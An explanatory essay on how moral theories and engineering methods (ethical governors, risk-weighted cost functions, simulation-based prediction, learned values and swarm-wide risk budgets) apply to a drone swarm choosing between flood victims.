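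Suppose a river has flooded, and one swarm can deliver life jackets and guide a boat to only one of two sites before the water rises further. At site A, eight people are on a factory roof. Each has a 30 per cent chance of dying without help and a 10 per cent chance with it. At site B, a woman is on top of her car in fast water. She has a 90 per cent chance of dying without help and a 20 per cent chance with it. Assume that these figures are accurate, that one person's survival doesn't affect another's, and that nobody knows anything else about the nine people.

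### Adding up the benefits

Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known group, count only well-being and add it up across everyone affected. If every life counts the same, helping at A prevents 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 deaths on average, while helping at B prevents 0.7, so the swarm should go to A. This rule suits software because it needs only a headcount and two risk estimates for each site. It can also favour the smaller group. If only three people were on the roof at A, helping there would prevent 0.6 deaths on average, so the swarm would go to B.

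But a utilitarian has to decide what to add up. Suppose the people on the roof are care-home residents with about 8 years left to live, and the woman has about 60. Helping at A then saves 12.8 years of life on average, and helping at B saves 42. The swarm should go to A if the aim is to save the most lives, but to B if the aim is to save the most years of life. An engineer told to "maximise the benefit" therefore still has to make a moral choice about which to count.

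The American philosopher John Rawls raised the more basic objection that utilitarianism ignores "the separateness of persons". A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation to live longer, because the same person suffers and benefits. On the river, the woman bears the loss and other people benefit. The benefit of 1.6 lives is a total that no single person receives, since each person on the roof gets only a 20-point drop in risk.

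### Comparing people one at a time

The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a theory that doesn't decide by the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, under this theory, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a thousand small complaints don't combine into a large one. A principle that sends the swarm to A would lower the woman's chance of survival by 70 percentage points, while one that sends it to B would lower the chance of each person on the roof by 20. The woman has the stronger complaint, so the swarm should go to B, even if the roof holds eight hundred people.

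That conclusion is easiest to accept when the larger group has little to lose. An example based on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit compares one person who suffers agony for a hundred years with a million people who each suffer it for one day less. The single sufferer has the strongest individual complaint, yet sparing the million seems far better. Contractualists can answer that the complaints are practically equal in strength, so they can break the tie by counting people. But that answer doesn't help the people on the roof, because losses of 70 and 20 points are too far apart to count as practically equal.

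Contractualism clearly favours B only if people compare their risks in advance, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. The figures of 70 and 20 points describe everyone's prospects before anybody knows who will drown. On the *ex post* view, people complain about what actually happened. If the swarm goes to B, there is about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁸) that at least one of the eight people at A dies, and that person will have lost their life rather than 20 points. Scanlon favoured the ex post view in his 1998 book, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists now prefer the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

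The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz gives an example of how that comparison can go wrong. A hundred people work in a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to be seriously injured. Somebody else could disarm the mine but would certainly catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker faces only a 1 per cent risk, so each has a weaker complaint than the person who would fall ill, and the mine is left in place. Software that compared people's risks one by one could make the same mistake in a flood, repeatedly choosing one person in obvious danger over a crowd in which somebody is almost sure to die.

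### Giving priority to the worst off

The woman at B has the most to gain, and she is also in the greatest danger. These are separate reasons to help her, and Parfit devised cases that test them separately. In one, a patient called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each. A doctor can prevent either all of Blue's pain or all of the others' pain. Parfit thought most people would help Blue. In another, everyone faces 100 days, and the doctor can spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone 10. Blue still has the most to gain, but Parfit found it clearly wrong to favour her. He argued that the reason to help Blue in the first case was that she was worse off than the others.

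The same test applies to the flood example. If all nine people face a 90 per cent risk, and help would reduce it by 20 points for each person at A or by 70 points for the woman at B, she still has the largest claim. But she is no longer worse off than anyone else, so priority to the worst off gives no reason to choose her.

With the original figures, giving absolute priority to the worst-off person means sending the swarm to B, however many people are on the roof. Prioritarians hold the milder view that a benefit counts for more when the recipient is badly off, so the choice depends on how much more. One way to give such priority is to score each person by the square root of their chance of survival. Raising the woman's chance from 10 to 80 per cent adds 0.58 to the score. Raising one person's chance at A from 70 to 90 per cent adds only 0.11, but eight such gains add 0.90, so A wins. Using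 a logarithm instead gives the badly off more priority. The gain is then 2.01 at A and 2.08 at B, so B narrowly wins, and no facts about the flood could show which formula is right.

A prioritarian could also apply the extra weight to how lives turn out, instead of to the risks people face beforehand. If everyone who drowns ends up equally badly off, each death prevented gets the same weight, and A is better after all, by 1.6 to 0.7.

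### Should the numbers count at all?

In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued that the size of a group is not in itself a reason to save it. Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* describes Taurek's main example, in which David needs a whole dose of a drug to survive and five other people need only a fifth of it each. None of the six stands to lose more than one life. Taurek was inclined to flip a coin, because it would give everyone the same chance of surviving.

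Contractualists find Taurek's reasoning hard to resist because they don't let the five pool their complaints either. Some reply by appealing to the complaint of a single member of the larger group. If there were one person on each side, the two claims would balance and a coin flip would be fair. If four more people join one side and the rescuer still flips a coin, each of the four can object that the rescuer is acting as if they weren't there. This reply lets the rescuer use numbers to break ties without adding up benefits, but only when the individual claims are equal, which they aren't on the river.

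Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examined another of Taurek's arguments, which starts from a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Taurek held that the arm's owner may save the arm, and that a bystander must have the same duties as the owner, so the bystander would have no duty to save the life. The comparison between owner and bystander is doubtful. People may be entitled to give their own limbs special weight, but a rescue service has no limb at stake, so that permission doesn't apply to it.

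Some positions fall between flipping a coin and always saving more people. *Don't Count on Taurek* describes one in which numbers "partly count", so the larger group gets a greater chance. A lottery weighted by numbers would give A eight chances in nine. Philosophers disagree about such lotteries. Bradley's *Saving People and Flipping Coins* lists Jens Timmermann as a defender of one kind and Iwao Hirose as an opponent. The table shows what the swarm would do on the river under several rules.

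| Rule | Chance that the swarm goes to A | Survival chance, each person at A | Survival chance, woman at B | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | 100% | 90% | 10% | 1.60 |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | 89% | 88% | 18% | 1.50 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 80% | 45% | 1.15 |
| Lottery that equalises survival | 11% | 72% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Always go to B | 0% | 70% | 80% | 0.70 |

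An "equal chance" can mean an equal chance of *help* or an equal chance of *survival*. The coin toss gives everyone an equal chance of help, but the people at A started out safer and remain much more likely to survive. Giving everyone an equal chance of survival requires a lottery that sends the swarm to B eight times out of nine, the reverse of the lottery weighted by numbers. That weighted lottery also ignores how much the drones could help at each site. It would still give A eight chances in nine if they could reduce each person's risk there by only one percentage point.

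A lottery makes most sense when the options are nearly equal, because it then prevents favouritism and saves almost as many lives as always choosing the better option. On the river, a coin toss saves 0.45 fewer lives on average than always going to A. Lawlor argues that numbers matter, but that it doesn't follow that rescuers must always save more people.

Another compromise, the Relevance View, lets smaller claims add up only if they are large enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Suppose they must be at least a quarter as large. The 20-point claims at A then count against the woman's 70-point claim, and A wins by 1.6 to 0.7. But van Gils (2019), in a thesis on Scanlon's theory, warns that the view works only when no more than two groups compete.

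The problem appears with a third site on the river, C, where 100 people would each gain 5 points, for a total of 5 lives. Their claims are a quarter the size of those at A, which is large enough to count against them, so C beats A. But they are too small to count against the woman's claim, so B beats C. Since A beats B, no site is best. A coordination algorithm that compared two sites at a time could keep redirecting the drones without settling on a site. In a real flood, with dozens of sites, such cycles would be a serious practical defect.

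### Harm, intention and liability

Many philosophers hold that people have rights against being harmed, and that respecting these rights matters more than producing a better total outcome. If the swarm goes to A, it fails to help the woman at B but doesn't take anything from her. If a drone took a raft that she had already tied to her car and carried it to A, it would violate her rights even if the raft saved more lives there. Rights therefore don't settle whether the swarm should go to A or B, but they do rule out some ways of helping at A.

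The doctrine of double effect adds a rule about intention. It forbids aiming at an innocent person's death, either as an end or as a means, although causing the same death as a side effect may be permissible. A doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients and let a sixth die, but may not withhold it from the sixth so that the patient's organs can be transplanted into the five. In war, it can permit an attack on a military target that will kill some civilians nearby, but it forbids killing the same number of civilians to break the population's morale. The usual version also requires a good enough reason for the harm, much as the legal rule of proportionality does.

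Scanlon rejects double effect. He points to a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits one person there and stops. Most people think diverting it is permissible, even though it uses that person as a means. Scanlon thinks intentions help predict what people will do next but don't directly determine whether an act is permissible.

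That disagreement matters less for software than it may seem, even if a machine cannot act for moral reasons. Software whose cost function counts frightened civilians as a gain will search for attacks that frighten more of them, while software that counts civilian deaths only as a cost will search for ways to avoid them. Defenders of double effect can condemn the first cost function for its aim, and Scanlon can condemn it for what it would predictably lead the swarm to do.

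The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), argues that whether someone may be attacked depends on what that person has done, not on whether they wear a uniform. People become *liable* to attack, meaning they lose their right not to be attacked, when they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat. A soldier defending a village against an unjust invasion poses no wrongful threat and so isn't liable, although the law allows the invaders to attack. Responsibility can vary in degree, since a conscript who believed false reports has a better excuse than an eager volunteer. Some civilians may also be liable, such as a minister who ordered the invasion.

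A drone cannot determine any of this from a uniform, and most armies would program their drones on the assumption that their own cause is just. McMahan accepts that the law should, for now, treat soldiers on both sides alike, partly because each side usually believes it is in the right. His theory is therefore a better guide for people deciding whether to fight than for software selecting targets. On the river, nobody is threatening anyone, so liability doesn't help to choose between A and B.

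### Ross's plural duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), denied that all duties derive from one principle. He listed several duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning favours, distributing benefits justly, helping others and avoiding harm. Each duty holds unless a weightier one conflicts with it, and Ross thought the duty not to harm was generally stricter than the duty to help.

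Ross's list of duties brings in facts that a headcount leaves out. The duty to help others favours A, where the swarm can save more lives. If an operator has told the woman over a loudspeaker that help is coming, and she has stayed on the car because of it, the duty to keep promises favours B. The duty of repair also favours B if the rescue service's own faulty warning sent her down the flooded road. Ross gave no formula for weighing these duties, so someone has to judge the particular case. This makes the list more useful for deciding what information the software should pass on to a person than for deciding what the software should do.

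### Acting when the right theory is uncertain

A rescue service can't wait for philosophers to agree on an ethical theory. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people should treat moral uncertainty much as they treat uncertainty about facts. They start from *credences*, or how likely someone thinks each theory is to be correct. For example, a rescue chief might give 60 per cent credence to adding up lives and 40 per cent to comparing individual claims before the event.

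The chief could follow the likelier theory and send the swarm to A, but the result of that rule depends on how the chief counts theories. If the chief splits the 60 per cent equally between adding up lives and adding up years of life, each gets 30 per cent. Comparing claims is then the likeliest theory at 40 per cent, and the swarm goes to B, even though both versions of adding up still favour A because nothing is known about anyone's age.

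Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids that problem, but ignores how wrong the other options might be. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Susan, a doctor who is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. One of her options is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and a second is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong either way, and it is the sensible choice because it avoids the risk of doing something terrible.

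MacAskill and colleagues therefore multiply an option's value under each theory by the credence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest total. On the river, adding up lives favours A by 0.9 lives (1.6 − 0.7). Comparing claims favours B by 50 percentage points in one person's chance of survival (70 − 20), or 0.5. Neither theory provides a rate for converting between these two scales. If their units count equally, A wins 0.54 to 0.20, after multiplying 0.9 by a credence of 0.6 and 0.5 by a credence of 0.4. If a unit of individual complaint matters three times as much, B wins 0.60 to 0.54.

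Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. A prioritarian gives more weight than a utilitarian does to benefits for the badly off relative to benefits for the well off. We can describe this as extra weight for the badly off or as a discount for the well off, and the choice of description changes how much is at stake under prioritarianism. MacAskill and colleagues argue that some comparisons are still possible, for instance between two theories that differ only over whether animals count. Where no comparison exists, they rescale the theories so that their scores have the same spread. With only these two options, rescaling makes the stakes equal under both theories, so the result depends only on the chief's credences, and A wins by 60 to 40.

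Multiplying by credence can also give extreme theories too much influence. If the chief has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which a death caused by a machine is a million times worse than a drowning, that theory could keep the swarm on the ground during every flood.

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. Newberry and Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In their preferred version, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a majority a reason to compromise, although the option with the most votes actually wins. The extreme theory about machines would have one delegate in a hundred, no matter how high the stakes are under that theory.

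In the chief's parliament, 60 delegates favor adding up lives and 40 favor comparing claims. If they are deciding only between A and B, they have little to trade, and A wins. Over a whole flood season, they could agree to help the person with the largest claim whenever this means losing less than half an expected life overall, and otherwise to save the most lives. Rescuing the woman would lose 0.9 expected lives, so the swarm would still go to A, but it would go to B if there were only five people on the roof.

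A parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. In Newberry and Ord's example, three theories have equal credence, and two-thirds of the delegates prefer the first of three options to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. Considering more decisions together reduces the damage, but makes it harder to work out what the parliament would decide. A committee could use this method to write a rescue policy over several weeks, but the method would be much less suitable for drones to calculate with in flight.

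### Can agreement supply the hard constraints?

A simpler proposal is for engineers to turn the points on which the theories agree into hard constraints, which the software may not break whatever the benefit. Accountable people would settle the trade-offs on which the theories differ in advance. Under all the theories, it would be wrong to keep a working swarm on the ground while all nine people waited, if it could safely help some of them. It would normally also be wrong to rank flood victims by race.

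But an option can be wrong under every theory and still be the best choice. Susan's safest option is one example. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives a second, in which water is rising and there are 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals inside it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, while partly blocking both kills every animal. Saving the canaries is best if all the animals have equal moral status, but saving the giraffes is best if a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Both views rank blocking neither second and partly blocking both last.

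A constraint against doing anything that every theory calls wrong would forbid leaving both shafts unblocked, although that may be the best compromise. A narrower constraint would exclude an option only when every theory ranks the same available alternative above it. That would rule out partly blocking both shafts and allow the other three options. It would also stop a swarm from dividing its drones between two sites if neither half could help anyone. The narrower constraint is sound, but it does not settle the choice between A and B.

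The more serious objection is that people can accept the same rule for different reasons. A contractualist rejects racial ranking because it fails to respect people, while a utilitarian rejects it for its effects on well-being and might accept it if those effects changed. "Never attack innocent people" has the same weakness. Someone who believes in double effect reads it as a ban on deliberately targeting them, and a utilitarian treats it as a rule that usually works well. McMahan would add that some soldiers are innocent and some civilians aren't. People who agree on the rule will therefore disagree in hard cases, where software most needs one.

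Risk narrows the agreement further. Nearly everyone would accept that a rescue swarm must not kill bystanders, but any drone over a town might fall on somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of air travel and dies when debris falls from an aircraft. If Jeb could veto every risk to himself, no aircraft could fly near his farm. A hard constraint on drones therefore needs a figure for acceptable risk, such as one death in ten million flights, and choosing that figure is the kind of trade-off the proposal leaves to people.

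Agreement also depends on which theories count. When everyone has an equal claim, nearly all the theories favor saving eight people before one, but Taurek's does not. Requiring unanimity would give his view a veto. Excluding it because few people share it means setting a minimum credence for a theory to count, so the constraints would depend on the weighing of theories that they were supposed to avoid.

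These objections don't defeat the proposal, but they mean that no one can present its hard constraints as already proved by all ethical theories. A hard constraint against attacking civilians is worth having, even if some theory would allow a rare exception, because the likely mistakes are grave and people can check the rule in advance. Accountable people must choose and defend such constraints, just as they must choose the trade-offs.

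Another reason to settle the trade-offs before a flood is that residents don't yet know whether they will be on the roof or on the car. Someone equally likely to be any of the nine people would have an 81 per cent chance of survival if the swarm goes to A and a 71 per cent chance if it goes to B. That is a good reason for a town to make saving the most expected lives its normal policy, and people who compare individual prospects can accept it too. The argument is weaker if the same people always lose. A family in a remote farmhouse can predict that the swarm will usually reach them last, and may reasonably ask for some priority or for other protection.

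A policy that seems fair beforehand may also be hard to carry out. The philosopher Frances Kamm compares two rules for ambulances. One lets them speed to hospital if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. The other forbids a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road if braking would cause five patients on board to die. Many people accept the first rule and reject the second, although the numbers are the same. A supervisor who can see the woman on the car may feel a similar reluctance to follow the policy. But by going to A the swarm would fail to save her, whereas the ambulance would kill the pedestrian. The people on the roof also have a claim, even if the camera shows none of their faces, so her visibility alone is a poor reason to change the priority.

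For rescue, then, the strongest starting point is for the swarm to save the most expected lives, give some extra weight to people in the greatest danger, and never harm one person to help others. Someone must still choose the size of that weight, which can change where the swarm goes. Doubling the woman's 0.7 gives 1.4 and sends the swarm to A, while multiplying it by 2.5 gives 1.75 and sends the swarm to B. The people who set the weight should publish it before the flood and explain to residents why they chose it.

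## How can ethical requirements be built into coordination software?

A town can publish how much priority it gives to people in the greatest danger, but an engineer has to turn that policy into calculations a drone can do in flight with incomplete data. The engineer can write rules that forbid certain actions, add ethical terms to the cost function, make the software predict the results of each action, or train it on people's judgements. Researchers have tried all four methods, mostly on single robots and vehicles. Groups of drones are harder to control this way, because each drone can obey a limit that the group as a whole breaks.

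### Rules that forbid an action

The best-known system of hard constraints is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented in 2009. They designed it for armed robots, as a checkpoint between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. The governor permits a use of force only if no active prohibition applies and at least one active obligation supports it. Otherwise it blocks the action and reports the rule responsible. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) argues that civil robots, such as those that care for elderly people, also need a way to enforce moral standards.

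The same logic suits a rescue drone that drops flotation packs. Suppose the drone is prohibited from releasing a pack within 5 metres of a person, because the pack could injure them, and obliged to release one upstream of anyone in the water who has nothing to hold on to. If a swimmer needs a pack and the drop point is clear, the drone releases it. If another swimmer drifts within 5 metres of the drop point, the drone holds the pack. If the swimmer who needed it has climbed onto a roof, the drone is neither prohibited from releasing the pack nor obliged to, so it keeps the pack for someone else.

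An inspector can check these rules before take-off, but the rules don't establish whether anyone is within 5 metres. The drone's camera software estimates this with a level of certainty, and a person sets the threshold for acting on the estimate. Arkin's team assumed that robots would eventually identify people accurately enough, and demonstrated the governor in a simulator. The governor's limits on civilian harm came from a table of values that the team called purely hypothetical. The demonstration showed that the software followed its rules, but not that the estimates and thresholds would be right in the field.

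A rule can also go wrong when a fact is missing. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a program for civil unmanned aircraft that concludes nothing is wrong whenever it has no record of a brake failure. This common programming shortcut means that the program reaches the same conclusion when a sensor has failed. Requiring a delivery drone to have positive evidence that a drop point is clear avoids the problem, but a muddy lens can then stop its deliveries.

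The governor's fallback is to do nothing, which a drone in the air can't do for long. If its battery is failing over a crowded town, any landing may break a rule. Dennis and colleagues therefore rank their rules and let the aircraft break the least serious ones when it has no better plan. In one of their tests, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff, and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. The ranking treats a collision with a manned aircraft as worst, followed by hitting people, hitting airport equipment and damaging the aircraft. The program compares the most serious rule each route might break, so it turns left.

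This ranking records only whether a plan may break a rule, not how likely that is or how many people it would affect. A route with a one-in-a-million chance of touching a person ranks below one that is certain to wreck the aircraft and a row of lights. That may be acceptable on a runway, but over a city nearly every route carries some risk to somebody and so breaks the rule about people. The ranking then can't separate a tiny risk from a large one. The researchers also supplied the program's facts themselves, by writing a stand-in route planner for each test scenario that listed the rules each route might break.

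### Cost functions that share out risk

A cost function can take account of how likely harm is and how many people it could affect. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents one for self-driving cars, and much of it would also work for drones above a street. It defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do, where harm ranges from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). A 2 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.01. The software estimates harm from the speeds and masses involved and the angle and place of impact, using a formula fitted to American crash records. It deliberately ignores age and gender.

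For each path the car could take, the software adds up several weighted terms:

- Total risk: everyone's risks added together, then divided by the number of people.
- Equality: the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
- The worst off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability.
- Responsibility: a discount on the risk to road users who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

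The term for the worst off leaves out probability, so it could easily outweigh the other terms. The software therefore raises the harm to a power of at least 1. With a power of 10, a harm of 0.5 counts as about 0.001.

The terms for total risk and equality can favor different choices. Suppose a drone can take any of three routes past the same three people.

| Route | Risk to each person (per million) | Average risk | Average difference | Score with equal weights |
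|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Y | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Z | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With equal weights, route Y has the lowest score, so the drone takes it, even though the three people's risks there add up to 9 instead of 6. If equality counts for less than a quarter as much as average risk, the drone takes route X. Equal weights also give routes X and Z the same score, although Z endangers two more people and makes nobody safer. A slightly higher weight on equality would give Z a lower score than X. An engineer can prevent this by first discarding any route that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody.

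Averaging causes a different problem in crowds. If route X passed 300 people and still endangered only one of them, its score would fall from 6 to 0.06. The time saved would count as much as before, but the danger to that one person would count a hundredth as much. Geisslinger and colleagues averaged the risks so that the same weights would work in busy and empty streets, which is sensible, but it makes a separate limit on individual risk essential. Their planner has a maximum acceptable risk and can choose a path that exceeds it only when every available path does. In that case, the software ignores speed and comfort and minimises risk.

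Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, giving the ethical terms equal weight. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were considerably lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the 100 highest risks to the car were similar. But pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm in crashes with both planners, which the researchers attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term.

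The equal weights were only an example, and the researchers leave the real weights and the maximum risk to public agreement. The method is most likely to fail in the choice of these values. A hard constraint that is too strict soon becomes obvious because the drone stops delivering. But a cost function with a bad weight keeps producing plans that look normal, and it may take hundreds of flights before anyone notices that the same street always bears the risk.

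### Predicting what each action will do

Applying either a rule or a cost function requires predicting what an action is likely to cause. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that made these predictions by simulation. Twice a second, a computer simulated about 30 actions that the robot could take next, looked 10 seconds ahead, and scored the danger to the robot and to anyone nearby. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole and a robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means falling into the hole.

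| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, because a collision is less dangerous than a fall.

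In the experiment, other small robots played the people and the hole existed only in software. When one person headed for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. The researchers then ran 33 tests in which two people headed for the hole at once. The robot saved at least one person in 19 runs (about 58 per cent), including 3 (9 per cent) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14, a count that Gizmodo also gives, quoting New Scientist.

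The two "people" started equally far from the hole, so the simulation gave neither priority, and the robot tried to reach both at once. It sometimes set off in time only because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, which let the simulation detect danger to one of them slightly earlier. The software also kept no memory of its last choice, so it could choose again every half-second.

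Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but decided against it because they thought such a rule needed an ethical justification rather than an engineering one. They were right about rules that specify which person to save. A rule that only makes the robot pick one person and stick with that choice needs much less justification, since saving one person is better than saving neither under almost any ethical theory, and even Taurek, who doubted that numbers count, would have flipped a coin to decide whom to save.

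A drone swarm that repeats its auction every few seconds can behave in the same way. Suppose a drone is flying to a rooftop 2 minutes away when a gust changes its estimates to 2.2 minutes for the rooftop and 2 minutes for a school. It turns towards the school, then turns back when the wind drops. A rule that drones change task only to save at least half a minute would prevent this. The rule must not apply when a drone receives important new information, such as a report that the rooftop is about to collapse.

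The other weakness of this method is its prediction. Winfield's robot assumed that each "person" would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, and frequent new simulations corrected the small errors. A swimmer who sees a drone and turns towards it would be harder to predict. The robot also relied on the laboratory's tracking system for everyone's position, and it could not respond to changes in its surroundings. Winfield (2014) claimed only that even a minimally ethical robot could be useful, not that this one was ethical in any formal sense. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he later expressed serious doubts about building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots, because unscrupulous people might tamper with them. Anyone who could edit the danger scores could change whom the robot protects.

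### Values learned from examples or written principles

If software can infer the weights from people's decisions, engineers don't have to choose every weight. A developer might show experienced rescue coordinators 500 pairs of flooded sites and record which site in each pair they would help first. A learning program then fits a formula that scores the chosen site higher in as many pairs as possible. The developer can instead write principles in ordinary language, such as "give priority to people in the greatest danger", and train a large language model to favour answers that fit them.

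The usual test compares the software's answers with people's answers to cases that weren't in the training data. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu ran this kind of comparison on four language models, using a range of ethical dilemmas, according to Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026). Agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show why the answers agree.

Suppose the coordinators always chose the larger group, and in 490 of the 500 pairs the larger group was also the nearer one, because most people lived around the drone station. Software that had learned to choose the nearer group would agree with the coordinators 98 per cent of the time. It would do about as well on new pairs from the same town, and the developer might dismiss the remaining 2 per cent as noise. In a valley where the larger group is nearer only half the time, the same software would agree with the coordinators only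 50 per cent of the time, even though they still chose the larger group.

Engineers call the condition that failed here "no distribution shift", meaning that the situations a system meets in use follow the same statistical pattern as its training data. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) uses it as an example of a testable assumption that may turn out false. Floods are likely to violate this assumption, because a rescue service most needs help in a disaster unlike those it has seen before.

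Written principles state the aim more directly, but a person or a model still has to interpret them. For example, "the greatest danger" could mean the highest chance of dying or the least time left. A man trapped in a cellar may have an even chance of survival but only ten minutes before the water reaches him, while a woman on a roof has a lower chance of surviving the next three hours. Training will push the model towards one interpretation, perhaps without the developer noticing.

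Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that collecting values from the people concerned does not guarantee that a system behaves correctly. One difficulty is that people's answers depend on the question. In Kamm's ambulance example, many people accept a general policy but reject one of its applications. This suggests that a swarm trained on survey answers about policies could behave differently from one trained on answers about single cases.

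For a rescue service, learned values therefore work best inside limits that engineers write by hand. The learned part can rank the sites, while a hard constraint keeps packs from falling on people and a cap limits the risk to each bystander. In the unfamiliar valley, the drones might still go to the wrong group first, and people could die as a result, but the drones couldn't break those limits to reach that group.

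### Limits for the whole group

If ten drones each keep to a 1 per cent limit on the risk of hitting the same bystander, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one hits that person can still reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues contains the same formula for combining independent risks, but applies it only to the car doing the planning. If ten such cars passed a cyclist, none would calculate their combined risk to the cyclist. Software for groups can have the same gap. *Velocity Obstacle Based Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) keeps each machine's own collision risk below a set figure, rather than limiting the total risk to someone beneath all of them.

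A group limit can use Boole's inequality, the mathematical fact that the chance of at least one of several things going wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to divide up the risks within a plan. If the town allows a total risk of 1 per cent to any bystander, the ten drones' individual limits must add up to no more than 1 per cent, which is 0.1 per cent each if they share it equally. The shares can also be unequal. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats risk as a resource to allocate where it is most useful. A drone with urgent medicine could get 0.55 per cent, leaving 0.05 per cent for each of the other nine.

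The inequality holds however the risks are related, but the limit it gives can be too strict. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out that it neglects correlations. Suppose the only danger is a gust that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring and would bring all ten drones down on the bystander at once. The chance of at least one hit is then 1 per cent, not the 9.6 per cent it would be if the drones' risks were independent. But the average number of hits is 0.1 in both cases, and ten drones falling together could do far more damage than one. A town should therefore say whether it is limiting the chance of any accident or the amount of harm.

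To enforce a group limit, the drones need a shared record of the risk they have already imposed. The simplest version divides the map into squares and gives each square an hourly risk budget. A drone reserves part of the budget before crossing a square, and once the budget is used up, later drones must fly around that square. This can still be unfair, because someone who walks through five squares may be exposed to risk from all five budgets, and a family living beside the drone station may be exposed to the full amount every hour of every flood. Adding up each person's risk would be more accurate, but would mean tracking people who haven't asked for help.

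Some duties also belong to the swarm as a whole. Suppose at least one drone must always watch a stranded family, and two are there. Either may leave while the other stays, but if both leave at once, each relying on the other, no drone is watching the family even though each drone's decision looked permissible. The software can prevent this by making a drone wait before leaving until another has confirmed that it is staying.

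### When the shared information is out of date

These group limits all depend on messages, and outdoors many messages don't arrive. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) measured the problem with eight small drones. Every half-second, each drone calculated a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked. The researchers then ordered all the drones to fly to the same point, as a faulty controller might. The software detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

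It did so even though only about 60 per cent of the messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculate that if a drone sends five messages in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent. This assumes that each message is lost independently, but a hill or a burnt-out radio that blocks one message will probably block all five. Messages can also arrive late. In the second round of flights, the slowest took almost 2.8 seconds, leaving little more than a second of a four-second forecast.

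Phillips and colleagues make the drones check whether a forecast has expired, and say that without a current one a drone's safety is at best uncertain. But here too, when no message arrives, the software detects no collision and the drone flies on. Braking at every missing message would be worse, because a drone listening to seven others would receive all seven messages in only about 3 per cent of rounds (0.6⁷). A more practical rule is to brake after five misses in a row from the same neighbour. At this loss rate, at least one of the seven neighbours would still trigger braking in about 7 per cent of five-message periods.

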